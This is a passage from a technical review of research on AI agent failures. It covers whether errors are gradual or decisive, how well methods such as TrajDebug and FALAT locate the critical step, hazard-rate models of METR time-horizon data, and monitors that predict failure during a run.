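All of these studies look for a step where a run went wrong, but some runs may have no such step. Lee (2026) argues in *Capable but Unreliable* that agents often drift gradually from the usual way of solving a task. The study used Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times, with tools such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. In 515 model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Comparing runs within these pairs rules out task difficulty and model ability as explanations for why some runs failed.

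For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. He then scored each run by how closely its own tools matched the list:

adherence = (tools in both the run and the list)/(tools in either)

If the list has three tools and a run uses two of them plus two others, its adherence is 2/5, or 0.4. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. This gap developed late, with no clear difference after 10, 25 or 50 percent of a run, a small one after 75 percent and a larger one at the end. A call to a tool outside the list made it 22.7 percentage points more likely that the next call would also be outside the list.

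Lee's own example appears to show a single mistake deciding a run, although he concludes that failure builds up gradually and that a single early mistake is not the usual cause. GLM-4.6 had to collect data about a software project and save it to a file. In a successful run, it finished in six steps. In a failed run, it made the same first five choices, switched to a different tool for fetching web pages at step 6, and then made 32 more calls outside the list without ever writing the file. Step 6 is the end of the successful run but only about a sixth of the way through the failed one, so comparing the two runs at the same percentage compares very different stages of the task.

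The score is also insensitive early on. Even a perfect run has low adherence at the halfway point, because the agent has not yet used the tools that the task requires at the end. And the score records only the names of tools, so the agent's mistake in the website example, misreading the result of an ordinary command, would not have changed its adherence.

The late gap could even be a result of failure, since an agent that cannot get a task to work may start trying other tools, which lowers its adherence after the real mistake. Lee compares runs with the same task and model, but he acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both its adherence and its success.

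*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for gradual failure. They studied 2,518 runs of software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake. About 43 percent of failed runs had no single decisive mistake. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, assigned a decisive error to every failed run, although both studies used Terminal-Bench.

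Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. A reasonable choice that turns out badly doesn't count, even if it decides the run. But an annotator who has to name a decisive error would probably pick that choice.

Their labels also show that errors are more common right after another error. In terminal tasks, 5.3 percent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1 percent of those that followed a wrong one. In software repair, the figures were 3.0 and 40.4 percent. Harder tasks may account for some of the difference, as with the failed edits in an earlier section. The figures also imply that wrong steps come in short series, averaging 2.4 steps in terminal tasks and 1.7 in software repair. The agent then takes a step that is correct in itself, but the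 earlier damage may remain. In 84 percent of failed runs in these two areas, the last step looked correct.

### How often does an error lead to failure?

As with the steps of a mathematical solution, early errors can cause most of the failures just because they are more common, even if agents repair most of them. So even if errors start early in failed runs, that does not show that an early error is more likely than a later one to cause failure.

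Researchers also have to count the errors in successful runs to find out how dangerous an error is. Four of the studies did this, but the table covers only three of them because Duan and colleagues split their success rates by how many of the errors the agent repaired. The 27 percent figures are calculated from the studies' published totals and percentages.

| Study | Tasks | Runs with an error that still succeeded (%) |
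|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Terminal | 27 |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | Web research | 27 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal | 19 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | 72 |

The two matching figures are partly a coincidence, since one study counts errors that agents repaired and the other leaves them out. The large gap between terminal tasks and software repair comes from a single study with one definition. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. In 76 percent of the software cases, the agents missed the mistake in their reasoning, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. Since the tasks also differ, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

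None of these percentages is broken down by when the error happened, so they cannot show whether early errors are easier to recover from than late ones.

The labels are also weak because annotators assign them in hindsight. Someone who knows that a run failed will look for a cause, and may mark as decisive a step that would have seemed a harmless detour in a successful run. Calling an error decisive also implies that the run would have succeeded without it, but the annotators did not test this by correcting the step and running the agent again. Early errors may be the hardest to label, since *TrajAudit* (2026), an automatic diagnosis method, identified far fewer of the decisive errors in the first fifth of a run than of those near the middle.

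Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between success and when an agent first used a tool outside the usual list. But using an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and successful agents did it too.

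## How well can the deciding mistake be located afterwards?

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tries to locate decisive errors automatically. It calls an error decisive if replacing it with a correct step, keeping all earlier steps unchanged and continuing correctly, would have turned failure into success. The critical step is the earliest decisive error.

### Problems with the definition

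Several steps in a run can meet this definition. In the invoice example, lines 3 and 8 are both decisive. If the model had re-added all the amounts at line 8 instead of just the last two, it would have found the mistake and finished with the right total. Line 3 is the critical step only because it comes first, and some methods don't use this rule. In *DeFA* (2026), when several steps qualify, a language model compares how directly each one explains the failure and how good the evidence for it is. Two methods could therefore find the same errors in a run and still pick different critical steps.

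The phrase "a correct continuation" causes more trouble because, taken literally, it makes the first error critical in any solvable task. Everything before that error is right, so replacing it with a correct step and continuing correctly must lead to success. Even an error that the agent repaired a moment later would count as critical, though Qi and colleagues want to exclude such errors.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) and *ReCast* (2026) avoid this by having the same fallible system continue after the correction. Under their version, some failures have no decisive step. If an agent books the wrong flight in step 4 and the wrong hotel in step 9, correcting only one still leaves a failed trip. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (*FALAT*, 2026) therefore look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, which here would be both bookings. However, the benchmark they use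 labels only one step per run.

Runs are also partly random, so a single successful rerun doesn't show that the correction helped, since the agent might have succeeded without it. As with branching tokens, measuring the correction's effect takes many continuations from both the original step and the corrected one.

### Replaying a run from a corrected step

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that showing what in a run's history caused a failure requires an experiment in which researchers restore the run at an intermediate point, change only the part of the history they blame, and let the agent continue. Reading the finished log cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Most methods predict the result of such a rerun without running it. In *Who Broke the System?*, for example,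 a language model reads the log and judges whether a correction would have worked.

*TrajAudit* labelled the decisive step in 102 failed runs by coding agents and actually reran 30 of them. For each rerun, it replaced the labelled step with a correct one, written without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 reruns succeeded.

This is good evidence that correcting the labelled step was enough. But the researchers report no reruns from the uncorrected step or with a correction elsewhere, so the result does not establish that the labelled step was the earliest decisive one. They also kept only runs that failed exactly one test, which makes it more likely that a single correction would be enough.

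A rerun must also start from the same state as the original, which can be hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of the language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but a language model might change its plan after an unexpected tool failure.

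### Results on Who&When

Most comparisons of automatic methods for locating the mistake use Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. It is also the main source of the multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied. CaptainAgent produced 126 of the runs, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and average 52 steps; they are called hand-crafted because people designed that system. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best automatic method found the exact step in 14.2 percent of runs.

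Later results are better, especially on the short runs. "Single prompt" means a model read the log and named a step, without any special procedure.

| Method | Model | Short runs (% exact) | Long runs (% exact) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8 | 18.9 | Rafi and colleagues |
| Single prompt | GPT-5.4 | 28.6 | 13.8 | Qi and colleagues |
| Single prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 20.7 | Qi and colleagues |
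| Single prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8 | 27.6 | Qi and colleagues |
| Single prompt | Qwen3-235B | 42.1 | 17.2 | Qi and colleagues |
| TrajDebug | Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 22.4 | Qi and colleagues |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0 | 25.9 | Rafi and colleagues |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0 | 29.1 | Rafi and colleagues |

FALAT first works out how the task should be solved from the task description, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer. It ignores the steps in between so that the run's faulty assumptions cannot shape the expected solution. It then flags steps that differ from that solution, traces which steps depend on which others, and discards those that only pass on an earlier error. On the long runs, the step it picked was within five steps of the labelled one 43 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model. A margin of five steps either side covers up to eleven steps, about a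 fifth of an average long run.

Rafi and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are not enough to locate errors reliably, but their comparison used models from 2025 and earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 with a single prompt does about as well as FALAT's best result on either kind of run. Each long run accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so small differences on the long runs mean little.

Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 long runs, or 45 percent, had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. None of the short runs crashed this way. In 25 of the 26 crashed runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21.

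The labels may be right, because an agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But correcting that mistake would have led to success only if the run had then avoided the rejected request, and nobody can tell whether it would have without reruns. A method's score on the long runs therefore depends partly on whether it agrees with doubtful labels.

### Tracing errors to the end of a run

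Failed runs usually contain many errors, and most of them did not cause the failure. Qi and colleagues had people mark every error in 50 failed runs from Who&When and a second collection. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that were not critical, the agents later repaired 62 percent. Another 7 percent remained but did no harm, such as a miscount that no later step used. The other 31 percent, about two per run, persisted to the end. A method that discarded every repaired or harmless error would therefore still have to pick the critical error out of roughly three.

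TrajDebug narrows the choice by tracking what happens to each error:

1. A language model prepares three versions of every step: one with full details, a summary, and brief notes. When it examines a step, it sees that step in full and the earlier ones in shorter form.
2. It looks for conflicts between the step and the task instructions, earlier parts of the run, or the step itself. It must quote both sides of the conflict from the log, or the method discards the finding.
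3. It groups conflicts that concern the same instruction or fact, so an error that shows up in ten steps counts once.
4. It checks whether the agent later resolved each error and whether the error left a mark on the outcome. An irreversible action leaves a mark, and so does a violation that persists in later steps or the final result. A repair also counts if it used up more than half of the run.
5. It keeps the errors that left a mark and chooses the one whose first step best explains the failure.

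In the invoice run, the wrong total in line 3 would remain a candidate because it affects the final sum. Step 4 of the procedure would rule out a wrong total in line 2 that the model corrected immediately.

Across seven datasets, TrajDebug raised Qwen3-235B's average accuracy from 25.7 to 34.1 percent. On the two datasets that Qi and colleagues built, accuracy was 30.1 percent with a single prompt and 38.6 percent with TrajDebug. It fell to 31.3 percent when they removed the check in step 4, so most of the gain depends on tracking which errors matter at the end.

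Better diagnoses may also help agents avoid failures. Qi and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 a diagnosis of each failed run and had it try the task again. Average success rose from 78.1 to 88.9 percent with TrajDebug's diagnoses and to 87.3 percent with single-prompt ones. They don't report results for retries without a diagnosis, so some of this gain may come from having a second chance. In a stricter test, they gave the agent diagnoses from one third of the tasks and measured its success on the rest. TrajDebug's diagnoses raised success by 5.7 percentage points, about ten more tasks out of 176, while the single-prompt diagnoses made almost no difference.

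*Error Trace Regression* uses statistics to estimate where a run went wrong, based on how unusual each step is compared with healthy runs. It reports a sensitivity of 0.81 for identifying the root-cause step, against 0.47 for a method based on step probabilities. Sensitivity does not count false alarms, so these figures are not comparable with the exact-answer percentages above.

### Long runs and early errors

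Errors are harder to find in longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 successful and failed agent runs in which people had labelled every step. A model was correct if it identified the first wrong step, or if it found no errors in a run that had none. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, was correct 65.8 percent of the time.

On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, this first-error accuracy fell by 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.49 points. Length may not account for the whole drop. In three of the four datasets, failed runs were longer than successful ones, so the longest runs probably included fewer without errors. The models Fan and colleagues examined closely tended to label too many steps as correct, which doesn't lower their accuracy on runs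 without errors.

People also find long runs difficult. Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each run. In customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, at least two annotators chose the same critical step in 98 percent of runs. In coding tasks averaging 120 steps, agreement fell to 92 percent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to avoid such labels, partly because they are costly and often ambiguous.

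TrajAudit's accuracy did not decline like this on longer runs. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the exact decisive step in 52.0 percent of all runs and 55.0 percent of those with at least 71 steps. It hides most of the tool output and lets the model open hidden parts when needed. It also starts with a preliminary diagnosis based on the failed test and its error message, information that TrajDebug did not have. Without this diagnosis, accuracy dropped to 34.3 percent.

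TrajAudit located the decisive error only 19 to 26 percent of the time when it fell in the first fifth of a run, depending on the underlying model, compared with 54 to 57 percent when it fell near the middle. An error in the middle follows a stretch of correct work, so the change is visible. But if an agent misunderstands the task in its first plan, every later step may fit that plan, and the log shows no change from correct to incorrect work. TrajAudit then tends to pick the step where the faulty plan first appears in the code, or where its effects are most obvious.

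### Labels that come too late

When TrajAudit picked the wrong step, its answer was later than the labelled step 81 percent of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. This is partly because it misses early errors most often, and an early error has more steps after it than before it. If the true error is at step 5 of 50, about nine in ten wrong answers would be too late even if the method guessed at random.

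Whatever its cause, this delay distorts any statistics based on such labels. TrajAudit's answer was wrong in 48 percent of runs, so about 39 percent of all its labels came too late and 9 percent too early. A study that used these labels to measure when agents go wrong would place the average error several steps too late, in runs that average 52 steps. It would also underestimate the risk of error in the opening steps and the delay between an error and its first visible sign.

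Automatic labels don't always err in this direction. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude's labels came before the human ones far more often than after them, partly because of the different definition described in the first section. Late labels can also be correct. In Qi and colleagues' own datasets, people often placed the critical error in the middle of a run or later, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information.

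The terminal-run timings in the previous section come from labels that a model drafted and people then finalized. Drafts that placed the error too late could also have shifted the final labels later. Fan and colleagues checked for a similar influence in their own data, where annotators had seen suggestions from three models. A new group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84 percent of steps, close to the 89 percent agreement among the original annotators. The influence was therefore probably small, although the check did not look at first errors separately. If late drafts did affect the terminal-run labels, the decisive errors typically came even earlier than the reported median of step 7.

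## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

Some researchers record only whether each run succeeded and how long its task was, without labelling errors. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. The shape of that decline might show whether an agent's hazard (its chance of failing at a given point if it has not failed already) rises or falls as it works.

### A half-life for agents

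Most of these analyses use data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, though for some tasks it relies on estimates instead. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

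A two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, and METR treats the horizon as a measure of difficulty rather than of working time.

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the constant-risk model from the first section, with minutes instead of steps. The 50 percent horizon h then acts as a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

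S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives it an 84 percent chance of success on a 15-minute task, compared with 80 percent on METR's own curve. The formula's estimate falls to 25 percent for a 118-minute task and 6 percent for a 236-minute one.

Ord judged that the formula fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, which has one more parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

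People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. Their success rate was about 50 percent at 1.5 hours, so with a constant hazard it would have dropped to 6 percent at 6 hours and 0.4 percent at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20 percent.

### Evidence for a falling hazard

The Weibull curve, a standard model in survival analysis, allows the hazard to change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

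Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard rises or falls, because the hazard at time t is proportional to t^(k − 1). If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.5, it halves whenever the elapsed time quadruples. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, and with k = 2 it doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles.

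In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. In these curves, a shape parameter k below 1 means that the hazard rate, the risk of failing at each moment given no failure so far, falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people. A Weibull curve has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well as one with a constant hazard rate, but the estimates were significantly below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

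The table compares success rates for three values of k, assuming the same 50 percent horizon.

| Task length relative to the horizon | k = 1 (%) | k = 0.6, agents (%) | k = 0.37, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| 1/10 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 74.4 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 19.7 |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but more failures on short ones. As models improved, s grew and k hardly changed. Newer models could therefore handle longer tasks at every success rate, but the shape of the decline stayed about the same.

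The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is one hour, its 99 percent horizon is 52 seconds with k = 1 and 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's curve type fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are very uncertain.

### Length as a difficulty rating

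Jacob Hilton offered an explanation that involves no hazard at all, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. Bradley–Terry models rate competitors such as chess players. If two players have scores A and B, the first wins with probability A/(A + B). Hilton treats the agent as one player and the task as the other, and makes the task's score proportional to its length. The agent's chance of success is then

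S(t) = h/(h + t)

This gives 50 percent at the horizon h, 33 percent at twice that length and 20 percent at four times.

The idea is that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard subtask, and that the hardest subtask decides the result. Hilton illustrates this by giving the agent and the task each as many random numbers as their score. The agent succeeds if its highest number is greater than the task's.

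METR's curve has the more general form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls. Hilton's model predicts β = 1. In METR's fits it was between 0.71 and 1.13 for the AI models and 0.56 for people. Hilton points out that errors in the measured task lengths would flatten the curve and push β below 1.

This model doesn't include any change over time, but mistaking its curve for a survival curve would give a hazard of 1/(h + t), which falls as t grows. A falling hazard in METR's data could therefore reflect how difficulty depends on task length, rather than any change during a run.

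Hilton considers both models incomplete because the constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors and his own leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face a sequence of subtasks of varying difficulty.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely increased. In a survival analysis, this would look like a stretch in which agents almost stop failing, but it may only mean that METR's 30-minute tasks are about as easy for AI as its 2-minute ones.

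### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The average hazard can fall even if the hazard of every single task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 percent risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20 percent risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5 percent. Runs on hard tasks soon fail, so the surviving runs are increasingly those on easy tasks:

| Step | Easy runs that have survived so far (%) | Hard runs that have survived so far (%) | Average hazard at this step (%) |
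|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 95.1 | 32.8 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 90.4 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 81.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

METR compares tasks of different lengths instead of following runs step by step, but the effect is the same. If half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, agents complete 50.6 percent of ten-step tasks and 49.1 percent of eleven-step tasks. That is a relative drop of 3 percent, which matches the average hazard at step 11.

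Ord had already suggested this in 2025 as a possible explanation for the human results, because METR's data combine people of different abilities. Mixed difficulty also complicates tests of live monitors (see the next section).

METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty for AI, even at similar lengths. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50 percent on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks.

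### What repeated runs can reveal

In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve of METR's type or a Weibull curve can never rule out a rising hazard within tasks, however precisely researchers measure it. Zhao assumes that a run on a task of length t succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the difficulty of the task and k describes how the hazard changes within it. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the overall curve flatter than the curves of single tasks. The k of a Weibull fit to the average is therefore only a lower limit for the k within tasks. An estimate of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, an ordinary Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which is even lower than the estimate that convinced Ord.

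Repeated runs provide the missing information because two runs of the same task share the same Z. If Z and t stay fixed, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This also holds on average across tasks if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If we plot success against the base-2 logarithm of task length, the curve for two successes is the curve for one success shifted left by 1/k.

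With a constant hazard, completing a ten-minute task twice is as hard as completing a twenty-minute task once. If the hazard rises, the second half of the twenty-minute task is riskier than the first, so a single task as hard as the two ten-minute ones is shorter than twenty minutes (about 14 minutes when k = 2). If the hazard falls, that single task is longer than twenty minutes (40 minutes when k = 0.5).

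For the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, two runs of a ten-step task both succeed 41.5 percent of the time, and so does a single run of a twenty-step task. The test therefore gives a factor of two, which correctly indicates that each task has a constant hazard, even though the average hazard across tasks falls from 10.5 to 3 percent.

### Results from METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The hazard falls over time if 1/k is above 1 and rises if it is below 1. No model had a 95 percent interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard, though Zhao notes that this does not rule one out.

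There was some evidence that the hazard rises as a task goes on for frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows results from the older release, based on pairs of runs that started at different times.

| Model | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval | Corresponding k |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.375 | 0.198 to 0.762 | 2.7 |
| o3 | 0.388 | 0.172 to 0.763 | 2.6 |
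| GPT-5 | 0.304 | 0.124 to 0.535 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.162 to 0.788 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.243 | 0.030 to 0.608 | 4.1 |

METR's figures for GPT-5 help explain why the estimates are so low. The agent had mixed results on a third of tasks. If it succeeds half the time on those, its overall success rate is 50 percent, and two runs both succeed on about 42 percent of tasks. On Zhao's fitted curve for GPT-5, success drops from 50 to 42 percent when a task becomes about 1.35 times as long. With a constant hazard, the task would have to be twice as long for the same drop.

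Zhao cites a similar result from another analysis of the same data. The task length at which a single run succeeds half the time was on average 2.33 times the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. If the hazard were constant, it would be 4 times that length.

Results from the newer release are less consistent. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of ten frontier models had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only pairs from different batches, the test was possible for only five models, and three of them had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured with human attempts, none of the ten did. This restriction also removes most of the longest tasks, since METR (2026) reports having such measurements for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in this release. Zhao could not determine which difference between the tasks was responsible for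 the change in results.

### What the test assumes

The test requires runs of the same task to be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If two runs share a problem such as a faulty server, their outcomes will match more often, and the test will falsely indicate a rising hazard. Comparing runs that started at different times removes part of this error. For the frontier models in the older release to have a constant hazard, the remaining correlation between runs would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77. That is high, but Zhao's check for correlation was too weak to rule it out.

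Zhao also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and that METR's type of curve describes the average success rate. The test does not require rising hazards within tasks to follow a Weibull curve. If the average hazard up to each point never increased, the shift could not be less than 1.

Errors in the human times can make the estimate of k too low or too high. Random errors make it too low, which hides a rising hazard. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not affect k if it changed all times by the same factor, because it would only stretch the time scale. But ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would appear shorter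 than they are, and the estimates of k would be too high.

The most doubtful assumption is that the first hour of a two-hour task carries the same risk as a one-hour task. Without it, a k above 1 means only that the difficulty of tasks for the agent rises faster than the time they take people. METR's data cannot test the assumption because no task appears at two lengths.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always solves some tasks and always fails the rest. The chance of two successes then equals the chance of one, the shift is zero, and the test gives an infinitely steep rise in the hazard, even if nothing changes during a run. Taken literally, the GPT-5 estimate means the hazard rises about fivefold whenever the elapsed time doubles. Much of that figure seems more likely to come from tasks that are always or never solved than from such a steep rise.

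### Does success fall faster than geometrically?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task.

Two models completed fewer of the longer tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. If long tasks are four times as long, it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, of them, but it completed 22.2 percent. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5 percent of short tasks. If medium tasks are twice as long, it should have completed 28.6 percent of them, but it completed 12.1 percent.

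The full results suggest the opposite. Mean success across all ten models was 76.3 percent on short tasks. Raising that to the fourth power predicts 34 percent on long tasks, but the models completed 50.5 percent on average. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it averages the models first, and taking the fourth power reduces weak models' success rates proportionally far more than strong models'. Calculating a prediction for each model and then averaging gives 46 percent, which is still below the actual result. Eight of the ten models did better than their own prediction, and Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse.

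The assumed factor of four also makes the predicted success rates too high. Short tasks take people at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30, so long tasks are at least six times as long. With an exponent of six instead of four, all ten models did better than predicted. Success did not fall further on tasks of two hours or more, where the mean success rate was 52.1 percent.

These figures are weak evidence of a falling hazard because, like METR's curve, they compare different tasks at different lengths. Document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes sometimes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. From the shortest to the longest group, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

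Khanal and colleagues attribute the decay to errors that make further errors more likely. But when errors cluster in this way, more runs have no errors at all for the same average error rate, as the first section showed. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask also rose from 1 percent on short tasks to 25 percent on the longest, which they see as a sign of the same dependence between errors. A simpler explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the start, as in the maze problems, where first errors came earlier when the route was longer.

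### Lengthening the same kind of task

Researchers can separate length from difficulty by building longer versions of the same task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called HORIZON, either by inserting necessary steps into a task or by joining several tasks into one. When tasks are joined, their separate success rates provide a baseline. If an agent completes each of two tasks 90 percent of the time, it should complete both 81 percent of the time, provided that combining them adds no difficulty. Any shortfall is due to the greater length or to having to coordinate the two.

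GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested on websites, a command line, databases and a simulation with two robot arms. In all four settings, success rates dropped sharply after the tasks had been extended a few times. The table gives the results for the robot arms. The last column shows the success rates expected for GPT-5-mini if the four levels contained one, two, three and four subtasks, each with the same risk of failure.

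| Level | GPT-5-mini (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Constant risk, GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| Second | 40.7 | 25.9 | 85.7 |
| Third | 25.9 | 11.1 | 79.4 |
| Longest | 7.4 | 3.7 | 73.5 |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from only 27 runs, but the drop is still far too large to fit a constant risk of failure. In these tasks the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved, so the drop does not show that the agent became less reliable as it worked. In one failed plan, the right arm picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second one without putting down the first, a mistake that cannot occur in a task with one cube. The longer task is therefore not just a continuation of the shorter one, as it would have to be for Zhao's interpretation of k as a changing hazard to hold.

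Lucky baseline results may also have contributed to the sharp drop in the web and command-line settings. Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed with a 100 percent success rate in a baseline test. If the agent's true success rate on each of two tasks is 70 percent, it would complete both 49 percent of the time even if the added length made neither task harder, but the drop would appear to start from 100 percent.

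The running sums and repeated operations discussed in an earlier section require nearly the same work at each step. The risk of failure rose with length in those tasks, partly through self-conditioning, but they involve little of the planning and exploration that agents do. Zhao proposes an experiment with more realistic tasks. Researchers would choose several stopping points in the same task and run an agent to each point repeatedly. Planting errors in some runs would help separate the effects of task difficulty, self-conditioning and recovery.

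## Can a monitor tell during a run that it will fail?

A monitor is meant to identify individual runs that are going wrong, which an average hazard cannot do. It is a separate program or model that reads a run so far and scores how likely the run is to fail. Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one.

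### Kinds of monitor

Some monitors are language models that read the text of a run. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one with 7 billion parameters on 61,315 short windows from finished coding runs. Each window held the step number and up to three recent actions with their results, and its label depended on whether the run eventually succeeded. They then tested an ensemble of five such models on new software repair runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At step 5, the ensemble's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65. They also asked six larger models to estimate the probability of failure from the same windows. Over all the checks in a run, the trained ensemble scored 0.56 to 0.62, while the larger models scored 0.60 to 0.75, with Claude Opus 5 the highest.

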